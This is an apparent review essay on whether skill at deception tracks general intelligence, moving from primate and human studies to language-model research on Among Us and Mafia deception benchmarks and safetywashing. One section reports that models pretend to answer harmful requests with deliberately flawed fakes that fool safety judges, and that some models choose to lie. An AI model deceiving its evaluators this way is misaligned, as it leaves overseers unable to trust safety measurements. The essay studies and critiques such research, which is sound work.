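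Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) made that comparison in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*. They searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates using tools, learning from one another, inventing new behaviour, and extracting hidden food, such as nuts from shells. They added counts of tactical deception from a published catalogue, and corrected all five measures for the number of articles about each species.

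Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, and a single factor explained about 65% of the variation. The last column of the table shows the results corrected for shared ancestry. Closely related species resemble each other partly because they inherited the same traits, so they are not fully independent evidence. The corrected analysis tests whether lineages that have diverged in one ability have also diverged in the others.

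| Measure | Loading on the general factor | Loading after correcting for ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.88 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Extracting hidden food | 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Social learning | 0.82 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Innovation | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Tactical deception | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Deception has the lowest loading in both columns. It shares 55% of its variation with the factor before the correction (0.74²) and 30% after it (0.55²).

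Even these figures somewhat overstate deception's link to the general factor, because deception is one of the five measures that define it. Reader and colleagues report correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 between deception and the other four measures, which imply that deception would correlate at a little over 0.6 with a simple total of those four. If scores followed a bell curve, a species in the top half for deception would have about a 70% chance of being in the top half for the rest. That is a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.4, compared with about 1.35 for children's lying and theory of mind.

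There is good evidence that the factor reflects real ability. It accounted for 36% of the variation in how well primates did on laboratory tests of cognition, and 23% after correcting for ancestry. It was also higher in species with a larger neocortex, but neither the factor nor the laboratory results were significantly related to group size. Reader and colleagues take this to suggest that social complexity may have mattered less to primate intelligence than many people believe, although they accept that group size is a crude measure of social complexity.

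One analysis by Reader and colleagues hints at a separate social component. When they added diet and group size and corrected for ancestry, they found two factors. Deception loaded about equally on the general factor (0.51) and on a second factor (0.52) that was closely tied to group size. They warn against making much of the second factor, which might be called Machiavellian intelligence, because their other analyses showed no such split.

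### Why cooperation favours deceivers

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, offer a different explanation of why some species deceive more than others. An animal can only cheat its companions out of help if they are in the habit of helping. Their model has pairs of animals meeting repeatedly. Each can do the other a favour, such as sharing food, which costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the receiver. There are three types of animal:

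- Conditional cooperators help those who help others and try to refuse cheats, but they help a known cheat by mistake a fraction *s* of the time.
- Honest defectors never help and do nothing to hide it.
- Tactical deceivers never help either, but they pay a cost *d* to hide it, for instance by cheating only when nobody is watching. This works with probability *q*.

A deceiver gets help whenever its deception works, and by mistake in a fraction *s* of the other cases. It therefore gets help in a fraction *q* + (1 − *q*)*s* of its meetings. In a population of cooperators, each cooperator earns *b* − *c* per meeting, and a lone deceiver earns *b*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*] − *d*.

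In one of McNally and Jackson's examples, receiving help is worth 1.5 (*b*), giving help takes away 0.5 (*c*), and an honest defector gets help 20% of the time (*s*). A cooperator therefore earns 1 and an honest defector earns 0.3. Suppose deceiving takes away 0.1. If deception works 80% of the time, the deceiver gets help in 84% of its meetings and earns 1.5 × 0.84 − 0.1 = 1.16, so deceivers spread. If it works half the time, the deceiver earns 0.8 and deception dies out.

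If deceivers kept succeeding 80% of the time, they would eventually replace all the cooperators. Nobody would then help anybody, so each deceiver would lose 0.1 by deceiving and gain nothing from it. Honest defectors, who avoid that loss, would eventually replace the deceivers.

More plausibly, cooperators get better at spotting deceit as they meet more of it. McNally and Jackson represent this by setting *q* to one minus the share of deceivers in the population. The first deceiver then always succeeds and earns 1.4, while cooperators earn 1. With the numbers above, deceivers increase until they make up half the population, when their deception works only half the time and both types earn 0.35. If deceivers became more common than that, they would earn less than cooperators and their share would fall. An honest defector would earn 0.15 and could not spread.

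This model doesn't require intelligence, because a deceiver in it is an animal with a fixed strategy. Intelligence could matter only if it made deception easier or more convincing. The model predicts that species that cooperate in more ways should also deceive more, since each form of cooperation gives deceivers something else to exploit.

To test this, McNally and Jackson gave 24 primate species one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. They checked whether this score predicted the number of deception records, controlling for research effort, shared ancestry and neocortex ratio (the size of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain).

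| Predictor | Free-ranging animals only | Including captive animals |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperativeness | 0.96 (p = 0.010) | 0.72 (p = 0.005) |
| Neocortex ratio | 0.83 (p = 0.20) | −0.04 (p = 0.93) |

Cooperativeness predicted deception in both analyses, but neocortex ratio did not predict it in either. The two predictors' coefficients are in different units, so their sizes are not comparable. When McNally and Jackson replaced the ratio with neocortex volume, which is closer to what Byrne and Corp had done, volume had no significant effect either.

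This result is weaker evidence against a link with intelligence than it looks. With so few species, the 95% interval for the neocortex coefficient in free-ranging animals runs from about −0.5 to 2.1, so the true effect could be large or absent. Controlling for neocortex ratio also doesn't fully control for general capability, since Reader and colleagues found that the ratio shares only 35% of its variation with their general factor. Among species that cooperate equally, those that deceive more could still use tools and innovate more. But the result shows that a species may deceive a lot because its social life offers many opportunities, and a count of deceptions does not distinguish opportunity from skill.

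### One catalogue of anecdotes

All three analyses take most or all of their deception records from one catalogue, which Byrne and Whiten published in 1990, so they do not independently confirm one another. If the catalogue exaggerates the differences between species, all three analyses will too.

The catalogue came from a questionnaire that Whiten and Byrne sent to 115 primatologists, asking for examples of behaviour that matched their definition of tactical deception. Field workers had often seen such behaviour but were reluctant to publish single anecdotes. For the 1988 version, Whiten and Byrne kept all 75 records they received, including some they thought dubious, to start a discussion about what should count as tactical deception. They said the records were not a representative sample of primates.

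Differences in research effort and observer bias can both distort such records. Suppose chimpanzees and lemurs both do something that might be deception 20 times in every thousand hours. If observers spend 10,000 hours with chimpanzees and 1,000 with lemurs, they will see 200 cases in chimpanzees and 20 in lemurs. Dividing by the hours of observation corrects for this difference. Observer bias is harder to remove. If people who study chimpanzees call half of these cases deception, and people who study lemurs call a tenth of them deception, the corrected rates are 10 and 2 per thousand hours. Chimpanzees then seem five times as deceptive as lemurs, although both species behave the same way.

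Whiten and Byrne themselves asked whether chimpanzees really are special or whether chimpanzee research attracts scientists who hope to find cleverness. Observers also know which species have a reputation for intelligence, which could bias their reports and produce a correlation between deception and brain size where none exists.

Even the correction for research effort is approximate. Nobody knows how many hours observers spent with each species, so researchers count papers instead. McNally and Jackson counted papers from 1982 to 2012, but the main catalogue closed less than halfway through that period. They added later reports of deception, and their results held with or without those reports. Still, they describe their comparison as initial support for their idea, not an authoritative test.

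Reader and colleagues provide the best evidence against the charge of bias. They repeated their analysis without the great apes, the animals observers are most likely to overrate, and got equivalent results. If observers were overlooking the cleverness of lemurs and their relatives, those species should have scored lower than monkeys on the general factor. They did not score significantly lower, though the data included only eight such species. Four of the five measures also came from a separate search of the literature. These checks make it unlikely that bias explains the whole factor. They are less reassuring about deception, which is harder to recognise than tool use because the observer has to judge what another animal was misled about.

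### Deceivers with small brains

Animals other than primates also deceive. Oesch lists reports of tactical deception in birds, foxes, squirrels and hoofed mammals. Two of the best-known cases come from animals with far smaller brains than an ape's. When a male mourning cuttlefish swims between a female and a rival male, he can show courtship markings on the side facing the female and a female's pattern on the side facing the rival. The rival then leaves him alone. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives alarm calls when no predator is near and takes the food that other animals drop as they flee. It also copies the alarms of other species, and when one call stops working it tends to try another.

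The cuttlefish's double display may be innate, even though the animal uses it only when certain other cuttlefish are present. The drongo is more flexible, but it could be following a simple rule such as "if that call failed, use a different one". If animals like these do poorly at most other tasks, they weaken the case for deception as a marker of general capability, just as the poker programs do. The likelihood ratio of 2.4 applies only to comparisons among primates.

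The variety of an animal's deceptions may be a better sign of general capability than their frequency. A drongo can deceive many times a day with basically one trick, whereas chimpanzees conceal food, hide their facial expressions and approach rivals by hidden routes. Reader and colleagues similarly suggest that larger brains mainly let animals apply flexible behaviour to more problems and with more sophistication, and have less to do with whether animals show it at all.

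Research since 2013 has not settled why large brains evolved. Some comparisons support the demands of social life as the explanation, while others support diet or a changeable environment. The result often depends on the species and brain measure researchers choose.

### Intelligence and lying in adults

With people, researchers can measure intelligence directly and compare it with how well each person lies. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues found a weak link between fluid intelligence and how believably people lied about their opinions. They measured fluid intelligence with 36 visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the puzzles explained about 3% of the variation in how credible the spoken lies were, and no detectable variation for the written lies.

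Three per cent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. Someone in the top half for intelligence would have about a 56% chance of being in the top half for lying, a likelihood ratio of about 1.25. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues suggest that intelligence matters when people have to speak immediately, whereas writing gives less intelligent people time to edit and catch up. That may be right, but they analysed speech and writing separately, and an effect can be significant in one and not the other even when the two don't reliably differ.

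In an experiment published in 2020, Michels and colleagues had 55 people each tell three stories about their own lives, one of them invented. The fewer raters who could identify the invented story, the better the person counted as a liar. The researchers detected no relation between this skill and intelligence.

Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, review an experiment on face-to-face lying that they had published the year before. Fifty-one adults sat in circles of five or six. On each turn, one person read a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth, then spoke for about 20 seconds. The others wrote down whether they believed the speaker. There were prizes of £50 for the most credible speaker and for the best judge.

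Wright and colleagues scored each speaker by comparing how often listeners doubted the person's lies with how often they doubted the person's true statements. Suppose listeners doubt 60% of Anna's lies and 40% of her true statements, which means they can partly tell when she is lying. If they doubt 60% of Ben's lies and 60% of his true statements, Ben is the better liar on this measure because lying makes him no less believable, even though listeners often doubt him.

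Wright and colleagues found that people who were good at detecting lies also told lies that were harder to detect (a correlation of 0.35). They call this a "deception-general" ability. It was not related to IQ, and they suggest it may come from practice or from paying close attention to other people. If they are right, skill at deception in adults is general only in that it covers both telling and detecting lies.

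Researchers who study bullshit have found a clearer link with intelligence. *Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence* (Turpin, Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with a total of 1,017 people. Participants explained made-up concepts, such as "subjunctive scaling", and others rated how accurate and satisfying the explanations seemed. The more intelligent participants produced better bullshit, and readers judged those who produced it to be more intelligent.

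*A Better Bullshitter Does Not Have to Be a Bigger Bullshitter* (Janičík and Čavojová, 2025) repeated this with 390 Slovak adults. Scores on a verbal analogies test correlated at 0.35 with bullshit ability, explaining 12% of the variation in it. A test of how many original ideas people could produce, such as uses for a broken pencil, explained only another 1%. How often people said they bullshitted in everyday life had no detectable relation to how well they did it.

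A convincing answer about nothing evidently makes people greatly overestimate its author's intelligence. How convincing raters found an explanation correlated at 0.87 with how intelligent they thought its author was, but their ratings of intelligence correlated at only 0.31 with scores on the analogies test.

Faking a personality test to get a job is closer to ordinary deception, because the applicant knows the true answers. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which more intelligent people were better at matching the profile an employer wanted. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* also reports weak to moderate correlations between faking and intelligence. But a high score for faking can mean that someone altered many answers or altered the right ones. *The “g” in Faking* therefore separates how much people fake from how well they do it, and measures how well by how closely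 their answers match what experts consider ideal for the job.

### Why the studies of adults disagree

| Study | People | What counted as skill | Relation to intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues | 319 spoken, 318 written | Judges believed a false statement of opinion | About 0.17 for speech, none found for writing |
| Michels and colleagues | 55 | Raters missed the invented story among three | None found |
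| Wright and colleagues | 31 with IQ scores | Listeners could not tell the person's lies from their truths | None found (all correlations under 0.184) |
| Turpin and colleagues | 1,017 | Raters found an explanation of a fake concept convincing | Positive |
| Janičík and Čavojová | 390 | The same | 0.35 with verbal ability |

Sample size explains much of the disagreement. Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and lying skill is 0.17. A study of 55 people would detect it only about one time in four, and a study of 31 people about one time in seven. Only 31 of the 51 players in the lying game took the IQ test. Wright and colleagues reported a correlation of no more than 0.184, and even a result of 0.184 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. So neither small study contradicts the larger ones.

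How the studies scored lying may matter just as much. In both studies that found no relation, raters had to tell a person's lies apart from the same person's true statements. Eloquence helps little on such a measure, because it makes the true statements more convincing too. The other studies scored only the false statement, so a person who sounds plausible about everything would do well. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues found that the statements judges believed were longer, more complex and more abstract, whether or not they were true. Intelligence may therefore make people more believable in general without making their lies harder to tell from their true statements. The evidence cannot settle this, because the studies that compared lies with true statements were also the smallest.

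In the bullshit studies, a person explaining "subjunctive scaling" has no truth to hide. The task mainly tests whether someone can produce a coherent paragraph about an unfamiliar subject, which is close to what a test of verbal ability measures. Researchers could test how much of the result is about deception by having the same people explain real concepts and checking whether intelligence helps them less. Janičík and Čavojová's results also count against the idea that writing cancels the advantage of intelligence, because their participants wrote their explanations too. Perhaps nearly everyone can write a passable argument for a familiar opinion, but only some people can write a plausible explanation of a meaningless phrase.

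Random error in scores can also hide real relationships. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues scored each person's spoken lying on a single lie with three judges, and people judging lies usually do little better than chance. Random error in a test multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of variation in its scores that is not random error. If only a quarter of the variation in the lying scores reflected lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.34 would appear as 0.17. By contrast, Janičík and Čavojová had six raters for each participant, dropped the highest and lowest ratings, and used each person's best explanation out of four.

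A narrow range of ability has a similar effect. If everyone in a study is about equally intelligent, differences in intelligence cannot explain why some of them lie better. If the correlation in the whole population is 0.35, it would be about 0.18 in a study of people whose intelligence varies half as much. Turpin's participants were undergraduates, as The Oikofuge's *More About Bullshit* points out, so the link in the general population may be stronger than in their data. The Slovak study sampled people to match the population in age, gender and education, which makes its figure of 0.35 easier to generalise.

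### From species to individuals

Among primate species, deception correlates at around 0.6 with other signs of intelligence. Among human adults, comparable correlations range from undetectable to 0.35. These results are compatible because, as Reader and colleagues warn, a pattern across species need not hold between individuals within a species.

In a hypothetical example, lemurs, macaques and chimpanzees average 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 for problem-solving and deceive their companions an average of one, four and nine times a year. Across species, the two averages are almost perfectly correlated. But the macaques that deceive most may be the low-ranking ones, which cannot take food by force. If rank has nothing to do with problem-solving, the correlation among macaques could be zero, and frequent deception would then indicate a macaque's rank but not its intelligence.

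Averaging across a species also removes much of the variation between individuals, such as differences in mood, practice and opportunity, so correlations between averages are often higher than correlations between individuals. Species also differ from each other far more than people do. An ape and a lemur have brains of very different sizes, while two adults in a psychology experiment have much the same mental abilities, and both have years of practice at talking to others.

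Differences between individuals are also a poor guide to differences between species. Even if more intelligent adults were no better at lying than others, elaborate lying might still require a human level of intelligence. To find out whether deception goes with general ability within a species, researchers would have to give the same individuals a deception task and many unrelated tests. Part of this work has been done. Reader and colleagues cite studies in which tamarins that did well on some of 11 laboratory tasks tended to do well on the others, as did chimpanzees across five tasks.

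## Deceptive skill and general capability in language models

Comparing deception with general ability is much easier in language models than in animals or people, because the same model can take any number of tests. Researchers can also tell a model to deceive, so its score depends less on whether it would deceive unasked. Hagendorff's 2024 experiments suggested that newer models deceive better than older ones, but the experiments used short written scenarios. Later experiments required models to write a lie that would convince a judge, or to keep up a lie in a game with other players.

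### Fake answers to harmful requests

Models usually refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for a chemical weapon recipe. Some models instead pretend to help, writing instructions that look right but would not work. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models produce more convincing fakes. They could not find out why only some models respond this way.

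According to Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, the researchers measured deceptive skill by telling each model not to refuse and instead to write an answer that seemed harmful but was safe and deliberately flawed. They used GPT-5-mini to remove refusals and gave the remaining answers to eight automatic judges: HarmBench, WildGuard, LlamaGuard, JailJudge, HarmScore, ShieldGemma, JailbreakBench and StrongReject. Developers normally use such judges to count how often attackers get harmful help from a model, so a judge that classifies a fake answer as harmful records a successful attack.

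Models with a higher LLM-Arena score, which reflects how often people prefer a model's answers to those of other models, fooled the judges more often. StrongReject and HarmScore are meant to check whether an answer would be useful, but the fake answers fooled them too. LlamaGuard seemed to do best, but only because it often misses harmful answers in general.

In a separate experiment on willingness to lie, Panfilov and colleagues told more than 80 models that they could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once, and asked them which to give up. The prompt gave examples of all three choices, so choosing to lie took no ingenuity. Grok-3 hardly ever chose to lie, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did. Across 41 models, the correlation between capability and choosing to lie was 0.21 (p = 0.18). With a sample of that size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1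 to 0.5, so more capable models may still be somewhat more willing to lie. Neither the kind of training a model had received, nor whether it reasoned before answering, nor its general tendency to lie explained the differences between models.

The skill experiment probably measures mainly how well a model writes plausible technical prose. A model that knows no chemistry can include a fatal flaw in a recipe without trying. The same fluency would presumably also make a model's genuine answers more convincing, so a better test would measure how well a judge can tell them from its fakes.

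All eight judges also had only the text to go on, and the fakes fooled them almost every time. Panfilov and colleagues trained a simple classifier called a linear probe to recognise dishonesty from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing). With three models of about 32 billion parameters, the probe caught more than 99% of these fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of ordinary answers.

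### Rating impostors in Among Us

Social deduction games require more sustained deception than a fake answer, which only has to fool a reader once. A few players have a secret role, and the others try to identify them by talking and voting. O'Gara presented Hoodwinked, an early example for language models, in 2023. According to *Lies We Can See*, stronger models deceived better in it, mainly by being more persuasive in discussion rather than by acting differently.

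*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a text version of the video game of the same name. Five crewmates walk around a map doing small tasks, while two impostors pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates when they can. If somebody reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players hold three rounds of discussion and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting both impostors, and the impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving to the 50-step limit. The prompts gave only the rules, with no examples of how to deceive.

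Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models and rated them with the Elo system, which comes from chess. Every model starts at 1500. If an impostor has rating *Rᵢ* and the crewmates' average rating is *R꜀*, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R꜀* − *Rᵢ*) / 400)).

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor that beats crewmates with the same rating gains 16 points, because its chance of winning was 50%. An impostor rated 1700 has a 76% chance of beating crewmates who average 1500, so it gains only 8 points if it wins and loses 24 if it doesn't. A model's rating stabilizes once it wins about as often as the formula predicts.

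Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave each model a deception Elo for its play as an impostor and a detection Elo for its play as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the other models. But smaller models and those without reasoning were about as good at detection as the leading ones. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress was improving models' deception more than their detection, at least up to April 2025, when they ran the games.

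A model with a higher rating as an impostor than as a crewmate isn't necessarily better at deceiving than at detecting deception, because the rules may favour one side. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso therefore compared each model with the average of all 18, and found that most reasoning models were better impostors than their crewmate ratings would suggest. In 400 other games between two models, Llama 3.3 70B won more often as an impostor and the much smaller Phi-4 won more often as a crewmate. This result fits the pattern, but it comes from only one pair of models.

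### Winning without deceiving anyone

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes Among Us as ideal for studying deception because impostors must deceive to survive and sabotage without exposure. But an impostor may also win because it finds lone crewmates quickly, picks a good moment to kill, stays out of sight until time runs out, or faces opponents who vote badly. An Elo rating used to measure deception includes all of these wins.

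In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) had 21 models play 8,718 games and asked the players for their suspicions before and after each discussion. An impostor's deception score is how far the discussion lowered the crewmates' average suspicion of it. For example, if Red is an impostor and the crewmates put the chance of that at 40% on average before the discussion and 25% afterwards, Red scores 0.15.

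Twenty of the models also played against one another, and Mirakhor compared their win ratings in each role with their skills:

| Role | Skill | Correlation with win rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crewmate | Identifying the impostors | 0.81 |
| Crewmate | Voting as a group | 0.83 |
| Impostor | Lowering the crewmates' suspicion | 0.22 |
| Impostor | Killing crewmates and surviving | 0.47 |

Ratings were a good guide to crewmates' skill at detection but a poor guide to impostors' skill at deception. The correlation between impostor rating and deception skill was 0.22, which is compatible with zero, and two other rating systems gave even lower figures. Killing crewmates predicted winning better than deception skill did, which is unsurprising because killing is itself a way to win.

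The role often mattered more than the model. Mirakhor had 37 pairs of models play each other in both roles, and in 26 pairs the crewmates won more often regardless of which model played them. When models played against copies of themselves, a lone impostor won fewer than 8% of games, while two impostors won 54% against four crewmates and 35% against five.

In the games against copies, every model had a negative deception score, from −0.167 to −0.005, meaning the crewmates were more suspicious of the impostor after the discussion than before. Mirakhor concludes that impostors won without ever successfully deceiving anyone. This doesn't follow, because suspicion might have risen even more if the impostor had said nothing. Suppose the crewmates think there is a 20% chance that Red is an impostor. A witness's account would have raised that to 60%, but Red's alibi keeps it down to 30%. Red has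 deceived them well but scores −0.10. A fairer measure would compare each discussion with a replay in which the impostor stays silent.

The simulator also helps the impostor lie. It chooses an alibi after each kill, offers three possible lies, and makes the impostor try again if it incriminates itself. Without that last check, the share of impostors' statements that contained a false alibi fell from 54.6% to 17.8%. Mirakhor added this help because models otherwise confessed to killings or failed to defend themselves, but it also hides differences in how well models can invent their own lies. The simulator also checks players' claims about their movements against its records and can tell the listeners that it has detected a lie, so even a well-told lie may fail.

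Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's results are compatible with Mirakhor's. Reasoning models may win more games as impostors because they are better at the whole game, without being much better at changing what the crewmates believe. The models may also differ in how they deceive. *Lies We Can See* reports that the models in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and an evasive player may be hard to catch even if it persuades no one.

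### Silent games and fixed judges

Apart Research's *Deception Scales* reports results from 146 games of So Long Sucker, in which players need allies but only one can win. In the simplest version with conversation, Gemini won 35% of the games and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, won 33%. In the most complex version, Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS won 10%. Apart Research takes this as evidence that skill at deception grows with task complexity, so simple tests underestimate it.

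But Gemini also won 70% of the most complex games when nobody could talk. Most of its advantage evidently did not depend on what it said, although a player can also deceive others by its moves. The percentages suggest that there were only about ten games of each complex version, so the difference between 70% and 90% is just two games.

Another approach is to have an outside judge, rather than the other players, try to identify the deceivers. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared games of the party game Mafia between language models with games between people. A language model read the record of each game and guessed which two players were the mafia, and the paper treats a lower rate of correct guesses as a sign of better deception. The same judge therefore assesses every deceiver, regardless of who won. The results still depend on that judge, since a language model may be better at reading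 people than at reading other models, or the reverse.

A game with only two sides may also require less reasoning than it seems to. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) points out that a model can win ordinary Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia, just by judging how suspicious each player looks. The paper adds a jester, who benefits from looking suspicious. Villagers then have to work out why a player looks suspicious before acting on it, and a werewolf can no longer assume that drawing suspicion to another player will help. A model that scores well in the ordinary game may be relying on one useful habit, so success in both versions would be better evidence of flexible reasoning about other players.

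### The general factor in model benchmarks

Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in the test scores of language models too, and Ruan and colleagues found that a few dimensions summarise most of the differences between models on standard benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index builds on the same pattern. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which puts models on a single scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

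Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the general factor to check whether tests of AI safety measure anything new. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning.
2. Find the single dimension along which the models differ most, and give each model a score on it. This is the capabilities component.
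3. Correlate the models' scores on a safety benchmark with their scores on that component.

If scores on a safety benchmark correlate strongly with general capability, a developer can raise the safety score just by building a more capable model, and can present ordinary progress as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a post about their paper, reports that they tested dozens of open models and found a high correlation for about half of the safety benchmarks.

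A high correlation between a test of deceptive skill and general capability would make deception a good marker of capability, but a redundant one for anybody who already has the other scores. Suppose the test correlates at 0.9 with the capabilities component, so that they share 81% of their variation. If another 15% of the variation in the deception scores is random error, only 4% is left for any separate skill at deceiving. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same error, the component would account for 25%, and as much as 60% would be left. A high score would then be much weaker evidence of general capability, but stronger evidence of a separate skill at deceiving.

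The fake answers to harmful requests seem closer to the first case, since they became more convincing as LLM-Arena scores rose. Lowering suspicion in Among Us does not fit that case. Mirakhor divided the models available only as a paid service into a more capable and a less capable group, and the more capable group was slightly worse at lowering suspicion (−0.096 compared with −0.082).

Ren and colleagues' method can show that general capability scores predict deception scores in current models, but not that one ability depends on the other, because more training may improve each separately.

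### Taking detection and size into account

Mirakhor sums up the results of the AmongUs-X benchmark as "Capacity buys detection, not deception." Among the 21 models that played against copies of themselves, those that were better at detecting impostors were much worse at lowering suspicion when they were impostors (a correlation of −0.75). A simple explanation is that good detectors had to deceive copies of themselves, which were also good detectors. This seems more plausible than the idea that understanding other players makes a model a worse liar.

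Partial correlation can test this explanation. AmongUs-X does not include a separate test of general capability, but the sizes of its 11 open-weight models are public, and size is a rough substitute. Mirakhor's scores for these models, with size measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters, give three correlations:

- Larger models were worse at lowering suspicion (−0.52).
- Larger models were better at detection (0.61).
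- Better detectors were worse at lowering suspicion (−0.85).

The link between size and deception that remains after removing detection skill is

(−0.52 + 0.61 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.61²) × (1 − 0.85²)) ≈ 0.

Larger models seem to have done worse at deceiving in these games only because their victims were better detectives. There is no sign that larger models were better deceivers either, though with only 11 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. Mirakhor also found that deception did not improve with size when open-weight models played against different opponents.

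When models played against copies of themselves, those that were better at lowering suspicion won more often as impostors (a correlation of 0.65). The correlation was only 0.22 when they played against one another. Applying the same correction for detection skill reduces the 0.65 to 0.16. Models that are poor detectors are easy to deceive and easy to beat, which is enough to produce most of the correlation in games against their own copies.

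Size is a poor measure of general capability, because a recent small model can outperform an older large one. A proper analysis would need a deception score, a general score and at least one other measure, such as theory of mind, for the same models. Panfilov and colleagues compared skill at faking answers with a general score, but a partial correlation needs a third measure. One could look up benchmark results for the 18 models that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso rated, but their deception rating is based on game wins, so what remained after controlling for general capability would still include skill at killing crewmates unseen.

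### Related models, refusals and familiar games

Mirakhor's 21 models belong to only seven families. Claude Haiku 4.5 appears both with and without extended reasoning, and each DeepSeek model is a retrained Llama or Qwen model. As with closely related primates, the models are not fully independent evidence.

If all 21 models were independent, the correlation of −0.75 between detection and lowering suspicion would have a 95% interval from about −0.89 to −0.47. Averaging the models in each family gives a similar correlation of −0.70, but with only seven families the interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.11, so there might be no relationship. Adding ten more versions of Claude and GPT would narrow the first interval without providing much new evidence.

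Refusals create another problem, because a model that refuses to lie can look like it lacks the ability. Panfilov and colleagues excluded answers in which a model plainly refused, but this does not remove half-hearted attempts. It could also make the comparison unfair if one model refuses the hardest requests and another attempts them all.

They dealt with a similar problem by using mathematics, where wrong answers are easy to recognise, and wrote the same problems with harmful and harmless themes. A model that solves the harmless version but gives a wrong answer to the harmful one probably doesn't lack mathematical ability. Altering a model's activations to make it more honest reduced such wrong answers from about 52% to 5%, which is further evidence that it could have solved the problems. Researchers could test deception in the same way, by checking whether a model that lies badly in one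 setting lies much better in a different story that requires the same reasoning.

Familiarity with the games can also raise scores, as it can on false-belief tests. People have written a lot online about Mafia, Werewolf and Among Us, including advice on how to play the impostor. More capable models have usually learned more from their training text, so they could score higher even if they were no better at deceiving anyone in an unfamiliar situation. Changing the rules helps, but models may have read about the changes too, since even the jester appears in some published versions of these games.

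Training for one game can also make up for a lack of general capability. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to detect deception in Avalon, a game in which two secretly evil players try to sabotage a group of five. The training data were annotated conversations from 250 games. On 25 unseen games, their best version outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and matched Claude Opus 5.5.

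Language models wrote nearly all of the conversations, using a list of 37 tactics, so the small model may partly have learned how those models portray a liar. But every trained version did better than the original Qwen3-8B on 20 games between people, so the training also helped outside the artificial conversations. The same kind of training could presumably produce a small model that lies well in Avalon, and its score would then be as weak a sign of its other abilities as a bluff is of Pluribus's.

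## Ability to deceive and willingness to deceive

The rules of Among Us require a model playing the impostor to deceive. Other tests count how often a model deceives without being asked to, and a model may score zero on these and still be able to deceive. Psychologists also have to separate ability from willingness when they study deception in people, and they have been collecting data on it for much longer.

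### Manipulative people and intelligence

Psychologists call Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy the dark triad. People who score high on these traits tend to manipulate others and care little about the harm. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples to test whether such people are unusually intelligent (the "evil genius" hypothesis) or whether less intelligent people turn to manipulation to compensate. The results supported neither hypothesis, because intelligence had no consistent relation with any of the three traits.

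Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, reached almost the same conclusion from 143 studies. The correlation with intelligence was 0.02 for both Machiavellianism and narcissism, and −0.08 for psychopathy. A person in the top half for Machiavellianism would therefore have about a 51% chance of being in the top half for intelligence. The small negative correlation for psychopathy seems to come from the part of the trait that covers impulsiveness and crime, and the part that covers superficial charm and manipulating people was unrelated to intelligence.

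These figures describe what people are inclined to do. Michels found little evidence that people who like manipulating others are also good at it, although researchers often assume they are. Michels also found no convincing evidence that people with high Machiavellianism scores plan carefully.

Tests of Machiavellianism usually ask people about themselves, and intelligent people are better at faking such questionnaires, so a clever manipulator may score low. This matters less for psychopathy, which most of the studies measured with a checklist that an assessor fills in. When Michels pooled the original psychopathy scores of 966 people from seven studies, the correlation with intelligence was −0.32, compared with about −0.1 within most of the studies. Each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship, in which case the evidence against the "evil genius"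 idea is stronger than most of the individual studies suggest.

### Lying when it pays

Sarzyńska, Falkiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive*, found a link between intelligence and lying. In two of their three experiments, people lay in a brain scanner and went on eight simulated speed dates. Each date asked 20 yes-or-no questions on a topic such as religion, and a smiley or a frown showed whether the date agreed with the answer. One date might be a devout Catholic and another a committed atheist, so nobody could please both by answering honestly. Participants were told that they could win dates over by being honest or by adapting their answers. The researchers had collected everyone's real opinions beforehand, so they could identify the lies.

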